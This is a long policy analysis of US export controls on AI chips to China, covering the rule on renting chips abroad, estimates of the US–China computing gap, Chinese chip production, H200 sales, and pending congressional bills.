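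The count covers a single data center or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without the provision on linked sites, an operator could divide 10,000 H200s among 14 buildings and need no license. A Chinese company might still rent 757 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because chips training the same model must constantly exchange data, but it would work well for inference, where each site can run its own copy of the model.

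BIS is less clear about how the count treats several customers. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another for "companies." If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H200s at the same site, their combined rental exceeds the limit, but neither rental does alone. The threshold alone also does not distinguish renting 2,000 chips for a day from renting them for a year, because TPP measures speed.

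The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. But a customer can switch the same chips from running a recommender to training a language model, so the operator has to know what the customer is using them for.

BIS will review applications case by case. A Chinese company that wants to buy chips for its own data center abroad still faces a presumption of denial, so the government now treats renting more leniently than buying.

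### Existing customers and the 90-day period

A data center that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If it continues without one, BIS says it will "face future export restrictions." Chips already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

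The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers later. An operator that bought 5,000 chips for Japanese customers would need a license before renting 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer, even though no chip would move.

### Licenses for five countries

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

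The table shows how both parts of the rule would apply to invented shipments of 5,000 B300s, assuming the exporter knows how the data center will use the chips.

| Destination | Chinese customers | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| US company's data center in Malaysia | None | No, but the exporter must report it |
| Malaysian company's data center in Malaysia | None | Yes |
| Data center in Japan | An AI developer renting 200 chips | No |
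| Data center in Japan | An AI developer renting 2,000 chips | Yes |
| Data center in Japan | A retailer renting 2,000 chips for recommendations | No |
| US company's data center in Malaysia | An AI developer renting 2,000 chips | Yes |

The new license requirement leaves a gap for data centers in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build one there and use it from abroad. The requirement does not apply because the chips are never exported.

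BIS also used the rule to repeal most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement and its controls on model weights. The new rule does not restrict most countries unless a data center there has large Chinese customers, and it relies on BIS to notice when smugglers move to a new country. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or license requirements.

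### Industry's objections and the business at risk

Companies can submit comments until January 19, 2027, and many formal objections are still to come. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be among the main subjects of the comments. An operator with sites in several countries may have to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would make its network less efficient.

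The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable." BIS had told companies for years that renting was allowed, so operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object if BIS now suggests they were breaking the rules. They have a weaker case against future restrictions, since BIS can change its policy.

According to Rhodium Group's summary, Huang and others in the industry argue more broadly that tighter controls will speed up China's efforts to supply itself and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. This argument is somewhat stronger for rentals than for sales because Beijing cannot use import permits to limit chips that stay abroad, though it could still tell Chinese companies not to rent them.

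SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about four times the highest estimate of Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in China through October. The comparison is rough, because cloud contracts can run for years and some of the delayed business may go ahead once operators have licenses. Still, it suggests that renting mattered more to Chinese companies than the licensed sales did.

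Nanos and colleagues report that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. The chips could end up on China's black market, because operators that have lost their tenants need buyers and dealers there can charge several times the US price for a Blackwell server.

### Licensed rental as an alternative to sale

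The US government could use the new licenses to allow some rentals, which would give it more control than allowing sales. Suppose a Chinese company gets 20,000 B300s that will last five years, and relations with Washington break down after 90 days. If the company rented the chips, it loses access after using about 5% of their lifetime computing, whereas a buyer would keep the chips for the full five years.

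But 90 days may be enough for a company to finish training a model, which it keeps after losing access to the chips. Revoking access only prevents later use of the chips, so it is more useful against inference, which needs chips for as long as people use the model, than against a single training run.

Whether revocation works also depends on the operator. A large American cloud company would almost certainly obey an order to cut off a customer. A smaller foreign company that earns most of its income from Chinese tenants has more reason to delay. Washington's main threat is to refuse it more chips, which is a weak threat if the company already has all it needs. The February deadline will be the first broad test of whether such operators comply.

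Monitoring has similar limits. An operator knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which is more than BIS can learn about an H200 in China. But the operator may not know what the customer is computing, and close inspection would expose the customer's trade secrets. License conditions could require operators to keep usage records and report very large jobs. These conditions would work best with regular checks on the chips' location, since an operator's records are of little use if the chips have been moved.

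A charge would be harder to collect on rentals than on sales. The 25% duty depends on bringing the chip through the United States, and a fee on the rental license would conflict with ECRA's ban on license fees. If American cloud companies rented out the chips, the government would at least collect ordinary taxes on their profits.

Supporters of denial can reply that, even with these safeguards, the customer still gets to use chips that Washington considers too dangerous to sell. A Chinese developer that rents 20,000 Blackwells can train a better model than one with the same number of H200s in Beijing. Renting is the safer policy only if the government licenses about as much computing power for rent as it would otherwise have licensed for sale. If officials approve much larger rentals because they can revoke the licenses, China could end up with more computing power than under the H200 licenses.

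## How each policy changes the gap in computing power

The US lead in computing power would be very different if Chinese companies could rent chips than if they were cut off, according to estimates in Rhodium Group's study of December 2, 2026. If Washington makes deals with Beijing, the US lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 times by 2030. If Washington strictly enforces its controls, the lead doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027 and reaches 17 or 5 times by 2030. In both cases, the 2030 figure depends on how many AI chips China can make for itself.

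### The two scenarios

Rhodium compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, wherever the chips are. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen and a rented one in Malaysia both count toward China's total. A chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents would apparently count toward both countries' totals.

In the deal-making scenario, which Rhodium calls transactional, Chinese companies rent US chips through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the government ends rental, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. Both scenarios depend on ending smuggling and unregulated rental, so they differ mainly in whether Chinese companies keep a legal way to use American chips.

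The table shows the US lead in each case, with China's computing power as a percentage of the US total in brackets.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (14%) | 5 times (20%) | 3 times (33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (8%) | 17 times (6%) | 5 times (20%) |

In 2027, US policy accounts for most of the difference in the US lead, because China cannot build and equip many new chip factories in a year. By 2030 it could have built them. Under strict enforcement, almost all of China's new computing power would come from its own chips, so the US lead depends heavily on how many it makes. Under the transactional policy, some of the computing power would come from rented chips, so the same change in Chinese production reduces the lead only from 5 times to 3 times.

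Rhodium calls Chinese production the dominant variable in the later years of the strict scenario, but policy matters about as much across both scenarios. The US has the same fivefold lead under strict enforcement with strong Chinese production as under the transactional policy with weak production. Strong production and the transactional policy each raise China's computing power, as a share of the US total, by about 13 or 14 percentage points.

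Washington has less control over Chinese production, so in that respect production still matters more to an American official. Even if strict enforcement succeeded completely, the American lead could be only fivefold. The United States can slow Chinese production through its controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but those controls depend on allies and are separate from the decision about whether to sell or rent finished chips.

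Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will probably keep the administration somewhere between the two policies.

### Why closing rental and smuggling could double the lead

An independent count of China's chips helps explain the jump from 6 to 12 times. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Leading chip designers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If the United States had three quarters of that total, it had about 15 million.

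The table removes one source of Chinese computing power at a time.

| Chinese computing power counted | H100-equivalents | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 2.84 million | 5.3 times |
| Without rented chips (1,026,000) | 1.82 million | 8.3 times |
| Also without smuggled chips (452,000) | 1.36 million | 11 times |
| Also without legal imports (460,000), leaving only Chinese-made chips | 0.90 million | 17 times |

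Counting rented chips makes the biggest difference. Without rented and smuggled chips, the US lead roughly doubles, much as it does in Rhodium's strict scenario. This comparison is rough because enforcement can stop new smuggling but cannot remove smuggled chips already in China. Those chips soon become a small part of the total, though, because both countries are adding new ones so quickly.

Grunewald estimated in November that smuggled and rented chips made up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk puts the share at just over half. The estimate for rented chips is the least certain because cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

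A companion article from ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million, based on how much AI people in China use. It estimated that running finished models takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working around the clock. Allowing for idle time and adding chips for training raised this to 558,000. The article then assumed that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, which gives a total of about 2.8 million. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million. Because the total depends so heavily on this assumption, the match between the two articles is weaker evidence than it seems.

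### Whether China can make enough chips

Rhodium's strong-production case looks optimistic beside Epoch AI's forecasts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Much of Huawei's output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in later. The stockpile will probably run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

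Epoch AI divides the gap in output into two parts, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte. These figures cover Huawei chips with Chinese-made HBM only:

- 2026: 73 times as much memory × 2.7 times the computing power per gigabyte = about 200 times
- 2028: 11 times as much memory × 9 times the computing power per gigabyte = about 100 times

China's memory shortage eases quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve so much in the same two years that the total gap only halves. For work that depends on memory bandwidth, such as generating a model's answers, Huawei does better, with about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

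In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China's HBM production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Even that may be too little to keep the US lead down to the 5 times that Rhodium gives for strict enforcement. If Nvidia's output stays at its 2028 level of nearly 100 million a year and three quarters of it goes to the United States, the country would add about 225 million from 2028 to 2030. China would need about 45 million to have a fifth as much. Huawei would make roughly 30 million over those three years if its output grew steadily from 1 million to 18 million a year. Other Chinese companies could supply much of the rest, but Nvidia's output is unlikely to stop growing, and this calculation excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

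The main argument for a faster rise is that China has plenty of capacity for logic dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced production lines to them. But a die is of limited use without fast memory, and Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips. If China solves the memory problem sooner than Epoch AI expects, Rhodium's strong case becomes much more plausible.

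### What H200 sales add

In Rhodium's strict scenario, the US withdraws the H200 licenses along with everything else, so the scenario does not show the effect of the licenses alone. Research institutes tried to estimate that effect before the sales began, and their estimates depend mostly on how many chips they assumed would be sold.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates the largest effect, counting only chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China. With unlimited H200 exports, that lead would shrink to between 1.3 and 4 times for 8-bit work, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American companies made full use of the 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell chips. IFP's starting ratios are much higher than Rhodium's because they exclude older and rented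 chips. The paper also predates BIS's 50% cap, and its lowest figures assume very strong Chinese demand.

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) took the cap into account and estimated that US customers had bought the equivalent of about 1.8 million H200s, counting AMD's MI325X, so the rule would allow about 890,000 to go to China. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of only 390,000 H200s in 2026, so full use of the cap would more than triple China's new supply. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) later estimated that up to a million chips could go to China, about four times Chinese production. Epoch AI has since put Huawei's 2026 output alone at more than twice the CNAS figure for the whole country, which would make it about equal to the maximum exports.

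The next table shows how much different volumes of sales would have changed the US lead at the end of 2026. For China, it adds Huawei's 2026 output to ChinaTalk's 2.84 million. For the United States, it adds three quarters of Nvidia's output to the earlier 15 million, for a total of about 32 million. It leaves out any growth in smuggling and rental during the year, so the differences between the rows are more reliable than the leads.

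| H200 and MI325X sales to China | China's total, in H100-equivalents | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 million | 8.6 times |
| About 100,000 H200s, roughly what Nvidia sold | 3.8 million | 8.4 times |
| Everything BIS had approved by May | 4.7 million | 6.8 times |
| All 3.4 million chips requested | at least 7.2 million | at most 4.5 times |

The H200s that Nvidia sold hardly changed the gap. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by early November. The approved volume would have cut the American lead by about a fifth. A fixed number of exports also matters less each year. CNAS opposes the sales but points out that the lead will widen anyway if US computing power keeps tripling annually while exports stay the same.

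Chip sales to China can also reduce US computing power. An H200 uses six stacks of memory, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, uses eight stacks of the same kind. If memory makers cannot produce more, the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 new H200s would otherwise have gone into 75,000 B200s. IFP calculates that the United States then loses 1.7 times the computing power of each H200 made for China.

Only newly made H200s can displace Blackwell production. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made about 250,000 more for China by March 2026. If IFP is right about the shortage, making those 250,000 delayed nearly 190,000 B200s. Nvidia then sold far fewer H200s in China than it already had in stock, so the United States may have given up Blackwell production for chips that China mostly never received.

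### The security case for keeping chips out

Supporters of denial argue that a larger lead is worth these efforts because Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. China has strong researchers and ample electricity, and it can obtain data. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for the AI company Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor under US control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the policy it recommends.

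According to David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also said in public that a shortage of advanced chips is the main thing holding them back, although they have no interest in encouraging more US controls. He puts Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, compared with 6.89 million from Nvidia. That is 1 to 2% of Nvidia's output, a lower share than Epoch AI estimates. The House Select Committee on China also blames China's weak chipmaking for its dependence on foreign cloud computing and its lagging models.

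The military argument starts from the difficulty of separating civilian from military users in China. CNAS cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology study of organizations that won several AI-related contracts from the Chinese armed forces. Nearly three quarters of these organizations were civilian companies that reported no state ownership. Chinese law also requires companies to assist the military and security services, so CNAS does not expect Alibaba, for example, to refuse a military customer and report it to Washington.

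A gap in total computing power is a poor guide to this danger. An army can run surveillance software or plan operations with a tiny fraction of a country's chips, and smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China. Denial would do more to limit how capable Chinese models become, and therefore how useful they are to the armed forces. CNAS notes that the Pentagon has contracts worth $800 million with four American AI companies, whose models also began as civilian products.

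### When AI speeds up AI research

The case for a large lead is stronger if AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Developers already use models to write code and make chips run more efficiently. Rhodium places such uses on a spectrum that ends in "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help. Rhodium thinks AI has not reached that stage but may be approaching it.

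The number of AI researchers a company can run at once depends on how many chips it has for inference, and testing their ideas takes additional chips. If better models find improvements faster, and those improvements produce still better models, a company with more chips could pull steadily ahead of its rivals. IFP argues that a lead in total inference capacity could then be the key to a lasting lead in AI. On this view, the United States has a limited time to use its advantage, and chips sold to China during that time do the most harm.

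Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow this process, and Rhodium uses his view to explain why supporters of limits on American AI also support tight export controls. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A country that waits while a close rival keeps going may lose its lead and some of its influence over how anyone uses the technology. According to Rhodium, the argument is therefore that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China is slowed at the same time.

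Amodei made an earlier version of the argument in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, after DeepSeek became the first Chinese company to produce a model near the frontier. The interviewer asked how he could support export controls after years of warnings about an AI race. He answered that the two positions were consistent because his concern was a race between equally matched rivals.

Rhodium's figures allow a rough estimate of how long denial could delay China. If China's computing power triples every year, it doubles in about 7.6 months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3), so raising the US lead from 6 to 12 times would set China back by about that long in computing power. That is two or three times as long as the wait Amodei suggests. If Chinese production is strong, however, the US lead in 2030 would be smaller than today's even with strict enforcement. Denial can allow time for a pause in the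 next few years, but relying on it for longer would be risky.

The two governments could also agree to slow AI development together. Denial might make an agreement more likely by giving Beijing something to gain from it, or less likely by convincing Beijing that Washington would use any pause to get further ahead. Amodei's argument depends on how likely such an agreement is, because if Beijing would never accept or keep one, slowing China by controlling chips is one of the few options left.

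Jensen Huang and others in the industry reply that self-improvement is another normal step in AI development. If progress is gradual, a lead of some months makes little difference, and the country that falls behind can catch up. Tighter controls would then cost American companies sales and encourage Chinese self-reliance in exchange for a small, temporary American advantage. Nvidia would earn revenue from those sales, so Huang has as clear an interest in this view as Anthropic has in the opposing one.

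Gradual progress in AI would weaken the case for denial without removing it. Companies would still need chips to serve their customers, and a country with several times as many chips could use AI on a much larger scale. But the harm from each chip sold would be modest, and easier to weigh against money or trade concessions. If progress suddenly accelerated, almost any price would look too low. No one can know in advance whether that will happen, which is a reason for caution about sales that cannot be reversed.

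### Whether algorithms matter more than chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that made up for a lack of chips with better methods. It reported using 2.788 million H800 hours to train its V3 model, which would take about 12 days on 10,000 H800s. ChinaTalk suspects the true figure was about 1.5 times as high, but even that is a small part of the roughly 300 million H100-equivalent hours it estimates China spends on training each year. The American Action Forum, a think tank, sees capable Chinese models built with limited computing power as a sign that technical adaptation can offset controls.

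The low cost of one training run leaves out most of what a developer needs chips for. Researchers find better methods by running many experiments, most of which fail. IFP argues that a larger stock of chips lets American companies try more designs. Once a company publishes a good method, its rivals can use it, and those with more chips can apply it on a larger scale. Better algorithms therefore let a company with few chips do much more than before, but they do not necessarily help it catch up.

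Denial becomes less effective at keeping China below any fixed level of capability as the number of chips needed to reach that level falls. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips this year and 20,000 in two years, controls that keep China from getting 100,000 will only delay when it reaches that capability. Denial works better for preserving a relative lead or gaining time to prepare.

### Chinese models a few months behind

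On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In October, Epoch AI found that open models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

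Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) rated China equal in AI models to a group of advanced economies it calls the G7+, but rated the G7+ dominant in chips and cloud computing. Critics of the controls see this contrast as proof of failure. A 2026 essay in the security journal Lawfare argues that three years of chip restrictions opened no lasting gap, and that the gap narrowed as Chinese companies built cheaper models and gave them away. On OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to different models, Chinese open models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That is good evidence of demand for cheap, open models, but a low price can attract users to a model that is not the best.

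The lead in chips has not produced an equally long lead in models, which is still a problem for supporters of denial. If computing power triples every year, a sixfold lead equals about 20 months of growth, but Chinese models trail by only three to seven months.

Part of the explanation may be that Chinese companies still had access to American chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS began mapping legal rentals abroad after the release of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, drew attention to them. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes them. A good model trained on American chips shows that the controls did not fully block access, but it is much weaker evidence of what Chinese developers could do if the controls worked.

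The present gap should also be compared with the gap that would exist if China had been free to buy all the chips it wanted. Chinese companies might then have matched or passed the American ones, and a three-month gap would be a modest success for export controls. They might just as easily have depended on Nvidia for longer and put less effort into efficient methods. The size of the present gap is not enough to tell which would have happened.

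Chinese companies can also shorten the gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This takes far fewer chips than discovering the same abilities independently. Companies that rely on it can stay close behind American models but not overtake them. Distillation complicates Amodei's argument, because a pause by the leading American companies would slow down anyone who learns from their models.

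In Raschka's comparison, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, further than Kimi, so some of the gap is between open and closed models rather than between China and the United States. Public scores also leave out any stronger models that companies keep for their own use. They measure how good a model is, but not how many people a company can serve with it or how many copies it can run for research, which depend much more directly on chips.

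The November restrictions will be a better test if Washington enforces them. *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Z.AI might delay GLM-5.5 from November to 2027, and that Moonshot might release a major model every twelve months or longer instead of every six. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. Even Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom analyst quoted in the article, said the gap "could persist for quite some time," though he expected China to compete well on affordable AI for everyday use.

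If Chinese models stay within a few months of the best American ones after a year without rented or newly smuggled chips, it will be hard to argue that chips are the main limit on them. A wider gap would support denial, but it would be hard to tell how much of it the chip controls caused. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their limits on distillation, the use of their models' answers to train other models, so Chinese developers may be losing access to chips and distillation at the same time.

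## Bills and proposals for the next policy

Congress is close to limiting the president's control over chip sales to China. The final text of the annual defense bill, which a senior House Republican released on December 8, 2026, would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Two other ideas would extend the commercial approach. Jensen Huang has said Nvidia would pay 25% on Blackwell sales if the government asked, and President Trump has considered taking a government stake in the company.

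| Proposal | Who decides | Chips covered | Effect on the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress can block licenses, and the law itself bans Blackwell sales for a time | Advanced AI chips | No payment on banned chips |
| GAIN AI Act | BIS, after US buyers have had the first chance to buy | Advanced AI chips bound for China and similar countries | None |
| Chip Security Act | BIS sets the tracking rules | Exported advanced AI chips | None |
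| Tighter controls if smuggling is confirmed | The administration | Not specified | Not specified |
| Blackwell sales for 25% | The president and BIS | Blackwell | Extends the duty to a new chip |
| Government stake in Nvidia | The president and Nvidia's board | Everything Nvidia sells | Gives the government a share of all profits |

The bills are not aimed at the 25% duty on the H200, which rests on a presidential proclamation.

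### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act as H.R. 6875 in December 2025, soon after Trump announced the H200 sales. He modeled it on Congress's review of arms sales. BIS would have to notify Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee before licensing advanced AI chips for China, and Congress would have 30 days to block the license. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, in a version that would also ban Blackwell sales for two years.

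The December text shortens the ban from two years to 18 months. If the ban starts when the defense bill becomes law, it will last until about June 2028, later than a two-year ban passed in January 2026 would have ended. Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips.

The 30-day review is weaker than it sounds. To block an arms sale, both houses must pass a resolution and, if the president vetoes it, override the veto with two-thirds majorities. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

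A review on that model would probably not have stopped the H200 licenses, since Trump had announced the sales himself and would have vetoed a resolution against them. A 30-day wait would also have made little difference, because the first chips took months to ship. The Blackwell ban would have made none, since it does not cover the H200, which Washington still allows into China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

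But with advance notice, Congress would have known much more. BIS had issued a first license by mid-March 2026, and Mast did not publish the list of buyers until November. Members could have asked in the spring why BIS was licensing tens of thousands of chips to companies on the Pentagon's list. BIS might have been more careful if it had expected those questions.

The review would not have affected the smuggling cases, because smugglers do not apply for licenses to ship to China. The remote access requirement would have greatly affected the rental trade if Congress had passed it a few years ago, when BIS still held that its rules did not cover renting. Much of the requirement now duplicates the November 2026 rule, but a law would be harder to undo. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule by announcing that it would not enforce it, and BIS can repeal the November rule without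 Congress's approval.

Supporters and opponents also disagree about who should hold the bargaining power. In January 2026 David Sacks endorsed a social media post that described the bill as an attempt to undermine Trump's authority. If the president cannot offer Blackwells, he has less to trade for rare earths or other Chinese concessions, but Beijing also has less reason to press him for the chips. Senate Democrats feared such a trade and held a news conference when Trump met Xi Jinping in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). If the main worry is that security controls have become negotiable, a fixed ban addresses it better than a review.

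### The defense bill and the next Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill of more than 4,000 pages, includes three chip measures: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other measures often try to attach them to it.

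Senator Jim Banks, Republican of Indiana, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own version on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The chip measures still needed the approval of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He publicly supported them for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

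The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the measures' progress to new bipartisan criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance with export controls. Lawmakers had been working on the bills for months. As of December 9, the House had not voted on the final text but could within days. The Senate must also pass it, and Trump could veto it. He vetoed an earlier defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

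Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong argue for acting now in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. They write that Washington cannot say it wants to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China can exploit. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt opposes including the chip provisions and warns against using the defense bill to harm the AI chip industry. When lawmakers moved to add the three measures in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

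The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the defense bill's sponsors will have to start again if it is not law by then. If it becomes law, the next Congress will have to decide whether to extend the Blackwell ban before it expires. Members of both parties also seem likely to keep investigating the administration's role in the sales. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that Scott threatened to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after Lutnick withdrew from a hearing, and that Lutnick then agreed to testify.

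### US buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would require chip companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Banks sponsored it with Senator Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate included it in its defense bill in 2025. Microsoft, which stood to benefit as a large buyer of Nvidia chips, publicly supported the bill. Nvidia said the bill would solve a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers of chips to serve foreign ones.

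The Business Times reports that Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove the act from the final defense bill. The act is not among the three chip measures in the 2026 bill either.

BIS has adopted part of the idea. Since January 2026, exporters of H200s have had to certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order. The act would have made this promise a legal right for American buyers, who could have complained if Nvidia served China first. It would probably have changed few H200 approvals, because Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of the chips in stock and its American customers mostly wanted Blackwells. It could have mattered more for newly made H200s, which use memory that could go into Blackwells, but only if the act counted a delayed Blackwell as a harm to US buyers.

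The act would have done little about smuggling. A smuggler who claims to be buying for a data center in Thailand does not appear to be selling to China, so the act's requirement would not have applied. For the same reason, the act would not have limited rental.

### Tracking chips and restricting chipmaking tools

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to be able to confirm their location, such as by timing their replies to a trusted server. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned their chips had been diverted. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and it has supporters in both parties. Nvidia has opposed building "kill switches" or back doors into chips, which it says hackers could exploit. That objection applies more to remote shutdown than to location checks, since a chip can report its location without letting anyone turn it off.

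Cotton's bill is the most likely to have changed the smuggling cases, because location checks could have exposed the fake servers in the Super Micro case. But the group allegedly shipped many of the real servers to China in April and May 2025, around the time Cotton introduced the bill, so Congress would have had to act at least a year earlier.

Location checks could have helped settle whether Megaspeed's chips were still in its data centers. They would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia, and they would not have changed the H200 approvals, because those chips were supposed to go to China.

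The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire says the version in the defense bill is weaker than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that companies can now sell to China. The act would not have affected the H200 licenses, chip smuggling or chip rental. But by 2030 it could matter more than the other measures, because Rhodium Group's estimates of the future US lead depend heavily on how many chips China can make itself.

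### Tightening the rules after a confirmed leak

Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said in late November 2026 that the government would tighten its controls if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China. Such a policy would leave the decision with the administration, and its effect would depend on what counts as confirmation.

By the time Hassett spoke, reporters had found dealers in China offering Blackwell servers for sale, and a defendant in the Super Micro case had pleaded guilty in October. Officials arguably had enough evidence by then if they require only credible evidence. If they require a court verdict on a particular shipment of Blackwells, they could wait years.

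Such a policy would have changed little in the smuggling cases, because it takes effect only after the chips have arrived, when the government cannot recall them. It also gives an administration that wants the sales to continue a reason not to investigate closely. It would have had no clear effect on the H200 approvals, because smuggled Blackwells do not show that anyone misused a licensed H200. BIS restricted the rental trade that same month without waiting for the confirmation Hassett described.

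### Selling Blackwells for 25%

Huang was answering House investigators, not describing a government proposal, when he said Nvidia would pay 25% on Blackwells. But in August 2025 Trump suggested that he might allow sales of a Blackwell with 30 to 50% less performance. Even with half the performance, a B300 would have a TPP of about 27,000, above the 21,000 ceiling in the January 2026 rule. BIS would have to raise the ceiling, and Trump would have to extend the duty to cover the new chip.

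The same rate would raise less money per unit of computing power. A server with eight B300s costs about $400,000 in the US, or about $50,000 per chip. The table assumes that the customs value equals the sale price and that a B300 does 2.5 times as much 8-bit work as an H200.

| | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Duty at 25% | $7,500 | $12,500 |
| Computing power, in H200s | 1 | 2.5 |
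| Duty per H200 of computing power | $7,500 | $5,000 |

The government would have to charge 37.5% on the B300 to collect $7,500 for the same amount of computing power. Nvidia might well sell Blackwells in China for more than the US price, which would raise the duty collected. Still, a percentage of the price is a poor measure of risk, because newer chips tend to deliver more computing power per dollar.

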